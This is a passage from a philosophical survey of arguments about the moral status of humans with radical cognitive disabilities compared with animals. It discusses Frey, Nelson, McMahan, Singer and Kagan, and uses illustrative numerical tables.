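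Most adults would also dread acquiring such a disability, but their dread is weak evidence about the lives of people born with one, because they imagine losing projects and relationships that those people never had. The dread may still reflect a reasonable belief that friendship and understanding make a life better. But someone can believe that one life is better to have than another without believing anything about whom researchers may use.

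Biller-Andorno asks who is to judge the quality of a life, and whether it could be lower than the person living it believes. Someone may also think their life is going badly and still value it. Frey does not make clear whether quality depends on how rich a life is now or on how rich it could become. A newborn's life has little richness now but a great deal of potential, while the life of a person with a fast-moving brain disease may be rich now but have little potential.

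Comparisons between species are harder still. In 1988 Frey wondered whether judging all lives by human-centred criteria made him guilty of an indirect speciesism. According to Biller-Andorno, his only answer was that the alternative, treating all life as equally valuable, is worse. In 1996 Frey proposed to judge the quality of animals' lives in terms appropriate to their species. Biller-Andorno replies that this yields one standard for mice and another for geese, with no way to compare them, and asks how anyone could impartially weigh human agency against the ability to fly.

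Frey faces a serious problem whichever standard he uses to compare lives. If he judges each animal only by the standards of its species, a flourishing mouse may score as highly as a flourishing human, and he loses his reason for thinking that the lives of ordinary adult humans have more value. If he uses one scale for all species, he has to defend the weight it gives to human abilities. He could still rank two lives when one is poorer in every respect, but few comparisons between a human and a rabbit are likely to be that simple.

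### Nelson's tragic harm

Nelson accepts that no one had yet met Frey's challenge to find a morally important difference between these humans and animals with similar capacities. He suggests that the humans differ in having suffered a tragedy. When a child is born with a radical cognitive disability, people grieve for the child as well as for the family. Nobody grieves over the birth of a healthy collie puppy, although its potential may be about the same as the child's.

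It is hard to say how the disability harms the child. A harm normally makes someone worse off than they would have been, but if the disability results from the child's basic genetic make-up, this child might never have existed with different genes. Nelson considers accepting that some harms do not make their victims worse off. He also suggests that, even if the child could not have had different genes, a treatment might have changed the genes' effects, so the same child could have developed ordinary capacities. A rat could not have had such capacities and remained the same rat. Readers who find this too metaphysical can say more simply that the child misses a kind of life it might have had, while a healthy animal can enjoy what its own kind of life offers.

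Nelson argues that it makes little sense to pity someone and then add to their burdens, unless the need is very great. Suppose that a disease as serious as AIDS began to spread through casual contact, and that researchers had to do painful experiments on either animals or humans with similar capacities. Nelson thinks that choosing the animals would not be arbitrary prejudice, because the humans have already suffered a severe harm and the animals have not.

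A critic might say that misfortune gives people no extra claim on those who did not cause it. Nelson replies that fairness counts against placing more burdens on the afflicted. He answers utilitarians that experimenting on these humans would weaken people's compassion, which does good elsewhere. Another objection is that he merely assumes that grief is appropriate for the humans and not for the animals. He answers that the harm is what matters, and that it would exist even if nobody mourned.

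Nelson recognises that his conclusion is modest. A great enough need could still justify using the humans, and he does not claim that all of them have a right to life or that animals lack one. His principle that researchers should spare those who have already suffered a harm also seems to imply that they should prefer a healthy collie to a disabled one as a subject. Nelson finds this counterintuitive and proposes to compare the disabled collie instead with a normal animal of another species that has similar capacities. But if the point is to share burdens fairly, it is unclear why comparisons between two collies, or between Ada and Ben, should not count.

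Nelson's defence also requires that the disability be a harm to the person who has it. Rivera rejects that premise, and McMahan questions whether lacking a capacity can be a misfortune for a human if it is not one for an animal.

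## McMahan and Singer: weaker protection from killing for some humans

Frey drew a conclusion about experiments from his ranking of lives. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer reach a milder one, mainly about killing. Both think it can be less wrong to kill a human with a radical cognitive disability than to kill a normal adult, but neither thinks the disability makes it less wrong to inflict pain on such a human. Both also want much stronger protection for animals.

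### How much a future matters to the one who will live it

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan finds it deeply implausible that the worst time to die is just after beginning to exist, or that a fetus would lose more by dying than a twenty-year-old. Both claims would follow if death were bad only because of the good life it takes away, since the most good lies ahead at the start of life.

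McMahan thinks that people have reason to care about their own futures because their minds now are linked to their minds later. They remember what they did, keep many of their beliefs and desires, and live to see their plans succeed or fail. These links can be strong or weak. A newborn will remember nothing of its first weeks and has none of the desires it will have at thirty, so it is connected to its adult life almost as weakly as to a stranger's. The strength of an interest in a future good therefore depends on how large the good is and how closely the individual is connected to the self who will enjoy it. McMahan calls this the time-relative interest account.

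An earlier paper, *Killing and Equality* (1995), also gave less weight to a future good if the individual did not want it. It added that death can make a person's past efforts pointless, which rarely if ever happens to an animal.

To apply the account to Ada and Ben, we can use 1 for the closest possible connection. Connections usually weaken with time, so each future year should have its own number, but an average is enough here.

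| | Good still to come | Average connection | Interest in going on living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Ben | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Newborn with ordinary prospects | 800 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Chimpanzee | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Dog | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

Ben has half as much at stake as Ada before the discount and a sixteenth as much after it, which is less than the chimpanzee has. The newborn stands to lose twice as much good as Ada, but its interest in living is an eighth as strong as hers.

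Ben's result depends heavily on a guess about his mind. If he recognises his sister, looks forward to her visits and has kept the same tastes for decades, a connection of 0.1 may be far too low. Raising it to 0.5 would give him an interest of 100.

The account also implies that there would be little reason, for the individual's own sake, to give a treatment that provided ordinary capacities, even though it would greatly improve the individual's life as a whole. McMahan accepts this, though many parents would find it hard to believe. Suppose such a treatment would raise the good in each of Ben's remaining years from 5 to 10. That would add 200 units to his life, but his present interest in them would be 20 at most, because so great a change would further weaken his connection to his future self.

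Injuries before birth raise a similar difficulty, because a fetus has only a weak interest in its later life. McMahan once argued that injuring a fetus is wrong because of the strong interests the later person would have. He still thinks this explanation is right in some cases, but not in many others. A woman whose spina bifida resulted from her mother's behaviour in pregnancy may love a partner and children she would not otherwise have had, and may have no reason to regret the injury. McMahan now compares many such injuries to causing a worse-off person to exist instead of a better-off one. His original explanation also seems unlikely to work for an injury that causes a radical cognitive disability, since the injury would prevent many of those strong interests from developing.

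On McMahan's view, weak psychological connections to one's future self can greatly reduce an interest in future benefits without greatly reducing an interest in avoiding imminent severe pain. He imagines that someone is about to erase all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain stays conscious, and then torture his body. He thinks it would be rational to fear the torture, although almost nothing would connect his mind before the erasure to his mind afterwards.

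### A second tier for persons

If the wrongness of killing depended only on the victim's interest in living, it would vary greatly among ordinary adults. When Ada is seventy-nine and has one good year left, her interest will be at most 10, half of Ben's at forty. Few people would think that killing her then would be half as wrong as killing him now.

McMahan tests the idea with an imagined case in which soldiers enter a village and shoot people for no reason. One soldier kills a twenty-year-old and another kills a ninety-year-old who would soon have died. Most people think the two killings are equally wrong, as the equal wrongness thesis implies. They think the same about killing a rich person and a poor one, or a gifted, cheerful person and a dull, gloomy one.

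McMahan looks for ways to explain this belief away. People might be judging the soldiers instead of their acts, but the killings still seem equally wrong to him when he imagines that the old person's killer acted with great reluctance. Both crimes might be so terrible that people overlook the difference. But if only the harm mattered, killing someone with a few weeks to live would not be a terrible crime. A bystander who could prevent only one killing should probably save the younger victim, but McMahan thinks this is because that death has worse consequences, not because that killing is more wrong.

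McMahan distinguishes the value of a life, which is how good it is for the person living it, from the worth of the individual, which depends on what kind of being that individual is. On his view, beings whose psychological capacities reach a certain threshold are persons, and killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect their worth. McMahan stipulates that all persons have equal worth, to avoid ranking ordinary adults by ability. For beings below the threshold, the wrongness of killing depends mainly on how much it harms the victim.

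The two tiers can lead to very different conclusions about killing and about pain. McMahan finds it plausible that the ninety-year-old should be saved from death over any number of stray dogs. But sparing just a few dogs a certain pain each would matter more than sparing the ninety-year-old the same pain. Harm can also matter when it is permissible to kill a person. If a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it towards either the twenty-year-old or the ninety-year-old, there is reason to choose the ninety-year-old because they have less to lose.

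On this view, Ada is protected from being killed because she is a person, not because her interest is 320, and she will keep that protection when her interest has fallen to 10. Ben is below the threshold, so the wrongness of killing him depends mainly on his interest of 20, though other things still matter, such as the difference between killing and letting die. This conclusion about Ben requires that he is not owed respect. Someone who showed that he was owed it on other grounds could accept every number in the table and still hold that killing him is as wrong as killing Ada.

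The second tier also makes it harder to say that pain matters equally. McMahan says that deliberately hurting a person is usually worse than causing an animal the same pain, partly because it fails to respect the person. If Ben is below the threshold, hurting him does not involve this failure, so it should be somewhat less wrong than hurting Ada. Yet McMahan wants to keep ordinary beliefs about causing pain to humans like Ben, and most people think hurting him is at least as bad as hurting Ada.

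### Singer on wanting to go on living

Singer reaches a similar conclusion about killing without a separate tier for persons. He gives equal pains equal weight, whoever feels them, and a being that is not aware of itself as existing over time may suffer just as much as one that is. But only a being with this awareness can want to go on living and have plans that its death would defeat.

In a passage BioEdge quotes, Singer says one might argue that killing a normal human who wants to go on living is more seriously wrong than killing an animal. He says this claim, whether or not it is sound, is not speciesist. But some humans with profound intellectual disabilities lack the capacity to want to go on living, or have it to a lower degree than some animals. It would therefore be speciesist to claim that killing a human is always worse than killing an animal. The graduated view recommended in *Speciesism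 and moral status* fits this reasoning.

Some defenders of animals think Singer still favours humans. Abolitionist Approach's *Challenging Peter Singer’s Paternity Claim* (2016) quotes him telling a newspaper that he cannot see the daily killing of millions of chickens as a tragedy on the same scale as the killing of millions of humans, who have "hopes and desires for the future", and asks how this is not speciesist. Singer can answer that he applies the same test to every species, so a chimpanzee that wanted to go on living would pass and a human with no idea of their own future would not. But people may apply the test unfairly if they are slow to recognise awareness of the future in animals, or in humans who cannot speak.

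Singer traces the difference between killing Ada and killing Ben to what each has at stake. This makes it harder for him than for McMahan to explain why killing someone with only weeks to live is as wrong as killing a twenty-year-old.

### Where beliefs about humans and animals should meet

If capacities were all that mattered, people would have to treat humans like Ben and animals with similar minds alike. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, sees three ways to do this:

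- Treat these humans as people have traditionally treated such animals.
- Treat these animals as people have traditionally treated such humans.
- Protect the animals more than people have traditionally done, and in some respects protect the humans less.

McMahan thinks only the third option is reasonable. The two standards may meet at different points for different kinds of treatment. For pain, he would keep the present standard for humans and raise the standard for animals to match it. For killing, he would change both standards, but the one for animals much more.

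He rejects simply raising animals to the human level because fully protecting anencephalic infants would then require fully protecting animals that could never be conscious. *Killing and Equality* concludes that the rule against killing such an infant for its organs is unreasonably strict.

This argument shows that mental capacities cannot justify full protection for every human, because an anencephalic infant has none. It does not show that conscious humans should lose any protection, since someone could draw the line at consciousness, give up full protection for anencephalic infants, and treat killing Ben or a chimpanzee as seriously as killing Ada. Most people would reject this view because killing a mouse might then be as bad as murder. That objection is serious, but it has nothing to do with anencephalic infants. McMahan's case for weakening Ben's protection therefore has to rest on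 his account of killing.

Lowering the human standard also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if the standards for humans and animals met at a much lower level, researchers could use humans with radical cognitive disabilities in any experiment, however harmful, that they could perform on animals with comparable minds. It adds that most thoughtful people would abhor the practical implications of giving these humans even a slightly lower status. McMahan can reply that he would forbid much of what people now do to animals. But if his stricter rules still permitted an experiment on a chimpanzee, Ben's capacities would give no reason to forbid the same experiment on Ben.

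### Whether a limited mind is a misfortune

Nelson thought that researchers should spare these humans because they had suffered a tragedy. McMahan doubts that a disability present from the beginning is a misfortune in itself, although he agrees that it limits how good a life can be. To show this limit, he imagines everyone living in the best possible surroundings for their abilities. He argues that humans with radical cognitive disabilities would still lack many of the most important goods, such as deep mutual understanding, difficult achievements and knowledge. If pleasure were the only good, they might do as well as anyone else, but so might some animals.

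But a limited capacity for well-being does not seem a misfortune for a dog. Most people would explain the difference by saying that a dog's life can be good by the standards of its species, while Ben's life is bad by human standards. McMahan calls this the Species Norm Account, and he tests it in two ways.

McMahan uses human evolution to test the view that how well off someone is depends on the norm for their species. The earliest humans may have had minds closer to those of living primates than to ours, yet they were as fully human as anyone alive today. If the norm is an average over the whole history of the species, our remote ancestors were badly off, though most of their close primate relatives were not. If the norm rises as humans evolve, the lives of people long dead keep getting worse, though nothing in them has changed. More humans may have lived since minds like ours became typical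 than before, but McMahan cannot see why their numbers should affect how well off anyone is.

The other test concerns age. If the norm is a typical adult, every infant is badly off. Comparing people with others of their own age avoids this, but mental decline is normal in extreme old age, so we could no longer call it a misfortune.

In 1996 McMahan proposed judging how fortunate an individual is by comparing their well-being with the well-being that would be possible with the highest capacities they have ever had or were born with the potential to have. On this view, a philosopher who loses most of his mental capacities to a stroke is terribly unfortunate, even if he is contented. Someone who never had the potential for greater capacities may be doing well.

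McMahan admits that this proposal has problems. Suppose two infants have the same mental capacities and will never develop further, but one lost ordinary potential through brain damage and the other never had it. The proposal implies that only the first is unfortunate, which seems arbitrary. McMahan answers that if doctors could help only one of them, it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other. He has no solution to the further problem of deciding what counts as potential. Doctors can sometimes improve a person's mind by supplying a chemical that the brain lacks, and we think of this as bringing out an ability that was already there. It is unclear why grafting in new brain tissue should be different.

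Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that McMahan could keep most of his account and still say that Ben is deprived. Grau thinks people can be deprived by falling short either of what was possible for them or of what is normal for their species. McMahan already allows comparisons with groups such as a person's nation or social class, and Grau asks why the species should not be one of them.

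This proposal deals well with the test about old age. Mental decline leaves old people worse off than they once were, so we can still call it a misfortune even if it is normal for their age. McMahan thinks it absurd that ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate if genetically enhanced ones came to outnumber them. Grau replies that if humans became far more intelligent, someone born with today's normal intelligence might well be deprived, and that McMahan's own comparisons with other people have the same implication.

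McMahan's 1996 paper suggests an answer. A poor American who is richer than most people in the world may still feel unfortunate compared with other Americans, because she identifies with other Americans. Humans with radical cognitive disabilities cannot identify with a group in this way. McMahan also thinks such comparisons are too arbitrary to show what justice requires. But he says only that people normally do the identifying themselves, and a family may identify their child with other children even if the child cannot.

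Grau seems right that a disability present from the beginning can be a deprivation in at least one ordinary sense. But he says himself that deprivation and moral status are separate questions. Ben could be deprived and still be below McMahan's threshold, so Grau's argument by itself does not show that Ben has stronger protection from being killed.

### Equality of fortune

If Ben's limited capacity is not a misfortune, it may not entitle him to compensation. In 1996 McMahan argued that humans like Ben fall outside principles of justice and equality, though others still owe them beneficence. By 2009 he was suggesting a principle of equality that would include them. It requires equality of fortune, meaning that people should be doing equally well relative to what is possible for them.

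Suppose that Ada could have at most 16 units of good a year and Ben at most 6. Ada has 10, about 63 per cent of her maximum, and Ben has 5, about 83 per cent of his, so Ben is more fortunate. If his carers neglected him and he fell to 2, he would have a strong claim to help. But he could lose a quarter of the good in his life, falling to 3.75, and still be as fortunate as Ada. Others would still have reason to prevent that loss out of beneficence, but not for the sake of equality of fortune.

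The principle also seems to apply to animals. McMahan thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because it would mainly require people to leave animals alone. This is plausible for healthy wild animals but less so for the many that starve or live with disease, since they are doing badly by any standard.

McMahan suggests that the belief in the equal status of humans with radical cognitive disabilities may not go as deep as some people suppose. Anyone who regards these humans as equals, and believes in equal well-being or in priority for the worse off, seems committed to large transfers of resources to them. Yet McMahan knows of nobody who argues that ordinary people should make large sacrifices to improve these humans' lives, or who wants to spend a disproportionate share of resources on them when the money would do more good elsewhere.

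The lack of demands for these transfers is weak evidence of what people believe about killing. People may not demand them because they do not believe in equal well-being or priority for the worse off, whatever they think about anyone's status. They may also think that extra money would achieve little once a person had good care. McMahan himself observed in 1996 that most of what egalitarians want to equalise, such as resources or opportunities, is something these humans either could not have equally or would gain nothing from having. Someone can also think that killing Ben would be murder without thinking that he is entitled to a very large share of public spending.

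### Protection through families

McMahan thinks that a human's relationships, as well as their capacities, can be a source of protection. In the 1996 paper he says that parents and siblings have special reasons to protect and care for a relative with a radical cognitive disability, and that everyone else must respect their love and commitment. So everyone else, even a visiting Martian, would have reasons to take special care of Ben that do not apply to most animals.

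McMahan gives much less weight to belonging to the same species. People outside their families are only marginally more closely related to these humans than to chimpanzees, and he thinks loyalty based on such a distant biological tie resembles loyalty to a race. He leaves open whether the tie could justify a small preference for these humans. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) adds that loyalty to the human species probably does more harm than good, because it benefits relatively few of these humans and encourages people to disregard the interests of vast numbers of animals.

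The same paper says that Martians might have to give these humans special treatment for much the same reason that they would have to give it to people's pets. One weakness of this protection is that it depends on somebody caring about them. McMahan says that if people may kill an animal that is nobody's pet to save several human lives, they may also kill a human with similar capacities for the same purpose, provided that no special relationships count against it. A person whose family has died or abandoned them, or whose parents agreed to the killing, could therefore have much less protection than Ben.

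McMahan makes a related point against the philosopher Stephen Mulhall, who thinks all humans have a claim on one another as fellow creatures. On one reading of Mulhall, humans with severe cognitive disabilities have their moral status because our practices recognise it. McMahan objects that their status would then have been lower when society left most of them neglected in dismal institutions, which he finds plainly unacceptable. His own view does not imply this, because it bases status on capacities, which neglect did not change. But it does imply that many people in those institutions had lost the extra protection that family ties provide.

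Others would still have a duty of beneficence to consider an abandoned person's interests, including an interest in not suffering. That duty would protect the person less from a painless death, since on McMahan's account their interest in living may be weak. Carers and friends can form new ties that matter as much as a family's, but a person in a badly run institution may have no such carers or friends.

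## Kagan: levels of status and what someone could have been

McMahan and Singer mostly confine their rankings to killing, but Kagan's hierarchy also applies to pain. He accepts that it puts humans with radical cognitive disabilities below other humans, but he softens the result by considering what they could have been. He uses "person" to mean any being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, so some humans are not persons and an unusual dog might be one.

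### Why those with more should count for more

Kagan's argument for hierarchy has two premises. The first is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, lists these features as the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and agency, which means having at least minimal preferences about how one's life goes. Either feature is enough for standing. A fly may have a trace of both, a dog has much more, and a typical adult human has more still. The second premise is that beings with more of these features should count for more, unless something prevents it. Together, the premises imply that people rank above animals, some animals above others, and some humans probably below the rest.

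A unitarian will deny the second premise, perhaps because they think any being that can suffer has a full claim on us, however simple its mind. Kagan offers the premise only as a presumption and relies on showing that hierarchy has more believable implications than unitarianism.

Kagan first had to deal with Singer's principle that similar interests deserve equal weight. Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism* presents the objection in Kagan's *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) as a dilemma about the word "similar". Interests might be similar if they contribute equally to well-being. But suppose that two prisoners suffer equally, and one is innocent while the other deserves punishment for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering matters more. If "similar" instead means alike in every morally relevant way, the principle is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether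 it matters morally who has the interest.

Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replied that Kagan had misconstrued the principle. According to Jaquet, Singer chose the first meaning and argued that equal consideration can justify punishing the guilty, since punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan was asking how much deserved suffering matters, not whether to punish. Jaquet seems right, but the objection gives little support to hierarchy, because a unitarian could make an exception for guilt and still deny that a more capable mind makes anyone's pain matter more.

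Kagan therefore needs cases where capacity itself seems to make a difference. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, describes one in which a castaway must kill a fish to survive. If the fish had as strong a right to life as a human, killing it would be wrong. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that the fish's right is weaker. The case works against unitarians who believe in rights, but a unitarian utilitarian can reply that the castaway has more to lose.

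Kagan's case of the two toothaches has a similar weakness, so Lloyd proposed comparing a human and a dog who each stub a toe. Lloyd reports that Kagan at first shared his intuition that the two pains matter equally. Kagan later felt inclined to say that the human's pain counts for more, though less strongly than with the toothaches.

To show how a hierarchy could fit the stubbed toes, Lloyd describes a formula that calculates a pain's badness by raising a number slightly above 1 to the power of the victim's status times the size of the pain. Suppose the number is 1.01, the human's status is 2 and the dog's is 1. A pain of 1 then has a badness of 1.02 for the human and 1.01 for the dog, but a pain of 200 has a badness of about 54 for the human and 7 for the dog. The formula is much less attractive when both victims are human. If Ben had half of Ada's status, his worst pains would count for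 about a seventh as much as hers.

### The argument from distribution

*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) sets out Kagan's main argument against unitarianism, which concerns who should get help. Even mice with good lives are much worse off than most people. If mice have the same status as people, any principle that favours the worse off will favour mice, and we may have to spend much of what we have on them. Kagan thinks it absurd that morality might require us to leave expensive cheese around for mice. He would rather give up equal status than stop caring about how well-being is distributed. He thinks the same problem arises whether we aim at equality, priority for the worse off, everyone having enough, or everyone getting what they deserve.

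Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that people usually have more to gain. In their example, $10 can buy either a malaria net for a person or cheese for a mouse. Suppose the net would give the person 10 units of good and the cheese would give the mouse 1. The choice then depends on how much extra weight we give the mouse's gain because the mouse is worse off.

| | Net for the person | Cheese for the mouse |
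|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10 | 1 |
| Mouse's gain counts 5 times as much | 10 | 5 |
| Mouse's gain counts 20 times as much | 10 | 20 |
| Mouse's gain counts 20 times as much, but the mouse has a status of 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

So a unitarian can favour the person by giving only moderate priority to the worse off. But moderate priority also does less for very poor people when they compete with rich ones. Brouwer and van der Deijl concede that their reply may not work for the principle that everyone should have enough.

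Brouwer and van der Deijl also doubt that people could do much for mice. Giving mice cheese might disturb their habitat, and we cannot greatly lengthen their lives or ask them what they would like. Kagan admits that there may not be much we can do. Brouwer and van der Deijl add that it is odd for Kagan to reject a theory for asking too much, since his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defended a very demanding morality.

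Ouyang instead challenges the intuition that the conclusion is absurd, and suspects that this intuition reflects "the bias of the powerful". An ancient Chinese emperor would have found it outlandish to give most of his wealth to ordinary people, but we do not trust his reaction. Ouyang cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks that power tends to make people less compassionate, more arrogant and more willing to treat subordinates as objects. The bias is probably worse towards animals, because humans have far more power over them than emperors had over their subjects, and animals cannot correct us by protesting or rebelling.

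Ouyang takes this to show only that we should not rely on the intuition that we needn't give most of our resources to animals, not that we should give them. It is most reasonable to suspect that intuition of bias when the resources would be our own. If a stranger's legacy could improve either a comfortable person's life or a mouse's life by the same small amount, anyone who chose the person might be favouring their own kind, but they would not be protecting their own wealth. In reply to another critic who blames bias, Elmore says that Kagan may have overcome it by careful reflection, and that specialists in animal ethics may have entrenched ideas of their own.

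But even if the intuition about mice is sound, it is hard to extend to humans like Ben. Hierarchy solves the problem by reducing the claims of badly off beings with low status. If Ben's life contains less good than Ada's, concern for the worse off is a reason to help him first, and lower status would weaken or cancel that reason. Hardly anyone thinks it absurd that being badly off gives Ben a stronger claim to help, though McMahan may be right that few people favour very large transfers to such humans.

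### Where humans with radical cognitive disabilities would rank

Kagan thinks moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, so he expects only about half a dozen levels of status. As an illustration, he puts great apes, dolphins, whales and squid just below persons. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, followed by rabbits, cows and squirrels, then by fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally by insects and spiders. People would usually assign an animal to a level by its species, but make exceptions for individuals whose capacities were clearly far above or below the norm. He imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin, becomes a person and starts to write poetry. The dog should then have the same status as us. By the same reasoning, humans who fall far short of being persons should have a lower status than other humans.

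Kagan admits that most people will find this hard to accept at first, but he thinks the alternatives are less plausible. He does not settle how much lower the status would be. These humans might share a level with the most intelligent animals, even if their capacities are less developed. Those with a reasonable degree of agency might rank above those with little or none. Or the best rules might give nearly everyone full status and reserve a lower status for the most extreme and unmistakable cases, because people are not good at identifying humans who fall just short of being persons.

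Another reason for placing these humans higher is that people may be unable to treat them as no better than animals with similar minds. Kagan is unsure whether this is true. If it is, the protection it offers is fragile because, like Frey's appeal to public outrage, it depends on other people's feelings.

How much a lower level matters to Ben also depends on how we should treat the beings on it. Kagan calls our present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and denies that hierarchy excuses it. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that he expects a finished theory to require at least vegetarianism and an end to hunting for pleasure. He even thinks that accepting hierarchy could help animals. Elmore quotes him as suspecting that many efforts to secure decent treatment for them will fail until more philosophers recognise that animals have a lower status than people.

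So if Ben shared a level with the great apes, we would owe him much better treatment than apes now get. But Kagan admits that he has not worked out the arguments against current practices, because they require a more detailed hierarchical theory than anyone yet has. Without that theory, we cannot tell how large a benefit would justify an experiment on Ben.

### What someone could have been

A being that is not a person has modal personhood if it could have been one. Kagan argued in 2016 that most people give weight to this fact without having a name for it. If so, they are not speciesists when they favour humans with radical cognitive disabilities over animals with similar minds. He was not confident that anyone could adequately defend the view, but thought it worth considering.

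On Kagan's later account, as Ouyang explains it, modal personhood can raise a being's status but cannot give standing to a being that has none. The potential to become a person works the same way, and it explains why an infant ranks above an animal with a similar mind.

Modal personhood also comes in degrees. The less that would have had to be different for someone to become a person, the closer they were to being one. Suppose that Ben's disability resulted from a brain injury shortly before birth. A woman called Cara has similar capacities because of a genetic condition, and Fido, an ordinary dog in Lloyd's paper, has similar capacities too. Ben would have become a person without the injury, and perhaps Cara would have if her genome had been slightly different. Fido might have become one in a world where gene therapy had given dogs advanced minds, but that world is very different from ours.

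Kagan's argument does not depend on exact figures, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose that full status is 1 and that actual capacities alone would give all three a status of 0.3. Suppose also that modal personhood can close up to half of the gap, in proportion to how close the possibility of being a person was.

| | Closeness to having been a person | Status | Weight of a pain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
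| Ada | already a person | 1 | 10 |
| Ben (brain injury) | 0.9 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| Cara (genetic condition) | 0.8 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| Fido | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Ben and Cara now rank well above Fido, but still well below Ada.

One advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on species. Lloyd imagines that gene editing splits humanity into two species, the A-humans and the B-humans, who cannot interbreed. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation is born with a mutation that causes a severe cognitive disability, but only a few B-humans are. If status depended on what is typical of a species, the disabled A-humans would rank below the disabled B-humans, though their minds are alike. Kagan can rank them equally, because they all came equally close to being persons.

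This case also helps Kagan against Singer, who objected in 2016 to the suggestion that someone's interests count for more if typical adults of their species are persons. Singer pointed out that defenders of natural law ethics commonly hold this view and that critics had already examined it at length. BioEdge notes that he compared it to natural law theorists' argument against abortion. The comparison fits a view about species better than a view about what each individual could have been.

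### Why it should matter

DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, asks why someone's status should depend at all on what they could have been. Kagan had observed that it can be rational to regret missing a good more when it was nearly obtained. DeGrazia agrees that football fans feel worse when a kick that would have won the game hits the post than when it goes wide, but the team gets no points in either case. Similarly, we may regret that an accident prevented someone from becoming a person without thinking that they should count for more because of it.

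Lloyd develops a possible answer from a suggestion in Smolkin (2019), *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*. It seems wrong that bad luck, such as an injury before birth, could take away most of the status someone would have had, and modal personhood would limit that loss.

Lloyd thinks this answer uses the wrong idea of luck. Suppose one child's parents lost their fortune on the stock market just before the child was born, while another child's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but an egalitarian would see no reason to help that child more, because both are poor through no fault of their own. Lloyd suspects that near misses seem worse mainly because of how they feel. If Bill Gates visits an office and hands out $100 bills while one employee is out buying coffee, the employee will probably be annoyed. But an employee who felt no annoyance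 would be no worse off than if Gates had never come.

Good luck creates another difficulty. Suppose a genetic fluke gives a dog, Romulus, the mind of a typical human. Kagan thinks Romulus should have full status, even though he could easily have been an ordinary dog. But if bad luck should not greatly lower a being's status, it is unclear why good luck should greatly raise it. Kagan calls this asymmetry puzzling.

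Luck could still be a reason to help Ben. Nelson thought researchers should spare humans who had already suffered a tragedy, and someone can agree without giving those humans a higher status. Similarly, a child whose parents lost a fortune may deserve help, but the loss doesn't make the child partly rich. Kagan has said he would be more comfortable if he could explain why modal personhood matters with more than "brute intuition". Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that Kagan can find such an explanation.

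### Genes, minds and enhanced dogs

Modal personhood raises the status only of those who could have been persons, and philosophers disagree about who they are. Some think that nobody could have begun life with a different genome, because the result would have been a different individual. If so, Cara could not have been a person, and her status falls from 0.58 to 0.3, the same as Fido's. Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would have produced someone else. But he admitted in 2016 to the intuition that a human who could not have been a person would rank no higher than an animal with comparable capacities.

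DeGrazia illustrates the result with two infants who will never be conscious, one because of a problem during development and the other because of its genes. If the second infant could not have existed with different genes, then only the first could have been a person, but it is implausible that this gives the first a higher status. On Kagan's later account neither infant has any standing, so this example no longer counts against him. But the same difficulty arises if both infants have a little consciousness.

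McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, finds Kagan's doubt about genes unconvincing. Perhaps a human body could have existed with different genes for brain growth, but McMahan thinks a normal adult could not have been someone who lacked those genes at conception. He also thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human organism, so none of us existed before consciousness began. If an injury removed the physical basis for becoming a person before Ben was conscious, the mind that appeared later never had the chance to become a person. McMahan believes most radical cognitive disabilities arise this early, so few humans would benefit from modal personhood. He acknowledges that his view of identity is controversial.

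Even if Kagan is right about identity, McMahan sees a problem with how he treats potential. Kagan's official definition of modal persons in 2016 left out beings that could still become persons, and McMahan argued that a future possibility seems to matter at least as much as a lost one. But if potential counts, a late-term fetus may be closer to being a person than an adult with a radical cognitive disability. If their present capacities are similar, the fetus's interests might matter more, and a late abortion might be more objectionable than killing the adult. McMahan expects most people to find this highly counterintuitive. Kagan's later account does count potential, so he would have to accept this ranking or explain why potential raises status less than a lost possibility does.

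Dogs might also gain status in this way. DeGrazia and McMahan both think that genetic enhancement could turn a dog into a person without replacing it with a different individual, especially if its mind developed gradually. Once the technology existed, any normal dog might have been a person, so its status would rise even if nobody ever used the technology on it. DeGrazia points out that dogs could then rank above a human whose genes had always ruled out personhood.

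Kagan can say that Fido would gain very little status while enhancement remained rare. But Lloyd imagines a world where nearly every puppy receives a therapy that makes dogs somewhat more intelligent. A dog called Rover misses out because of a mix-up at the vet's. On Kagan's view, Rover should rank above an otherwise identical dog in a world without the therapy, because he came very close to having the greater capacities. Treating modal status as all or nothing would be worse, because at some point treating one more puppy would raise the status of every untreated dog.

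### Lloyd's dilemma

Lloyd turns these difficulties into a dilemma for anyone who ranks typical humans well above animals. If status depends on actual capacities, some humans will rank about as low as animals do, which Lloyd thinks unacceptable. If it depends on something else, such as the typical capacities of a species or what someone could have been, these humans can rank higher, but it is hard to see why facts so remote from the individual's own capacities should matter so much.

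Kagan's compromise has both problems to some degree. With the numbers above, Ben ranks well below Ada, and about half of his status comes from a possibility that was never realised. If Kagan let modal personhood close 95 per cent of the gap instead of half, Ben's status would be about 0.9, but two thirds of it would depend on what he could have been.

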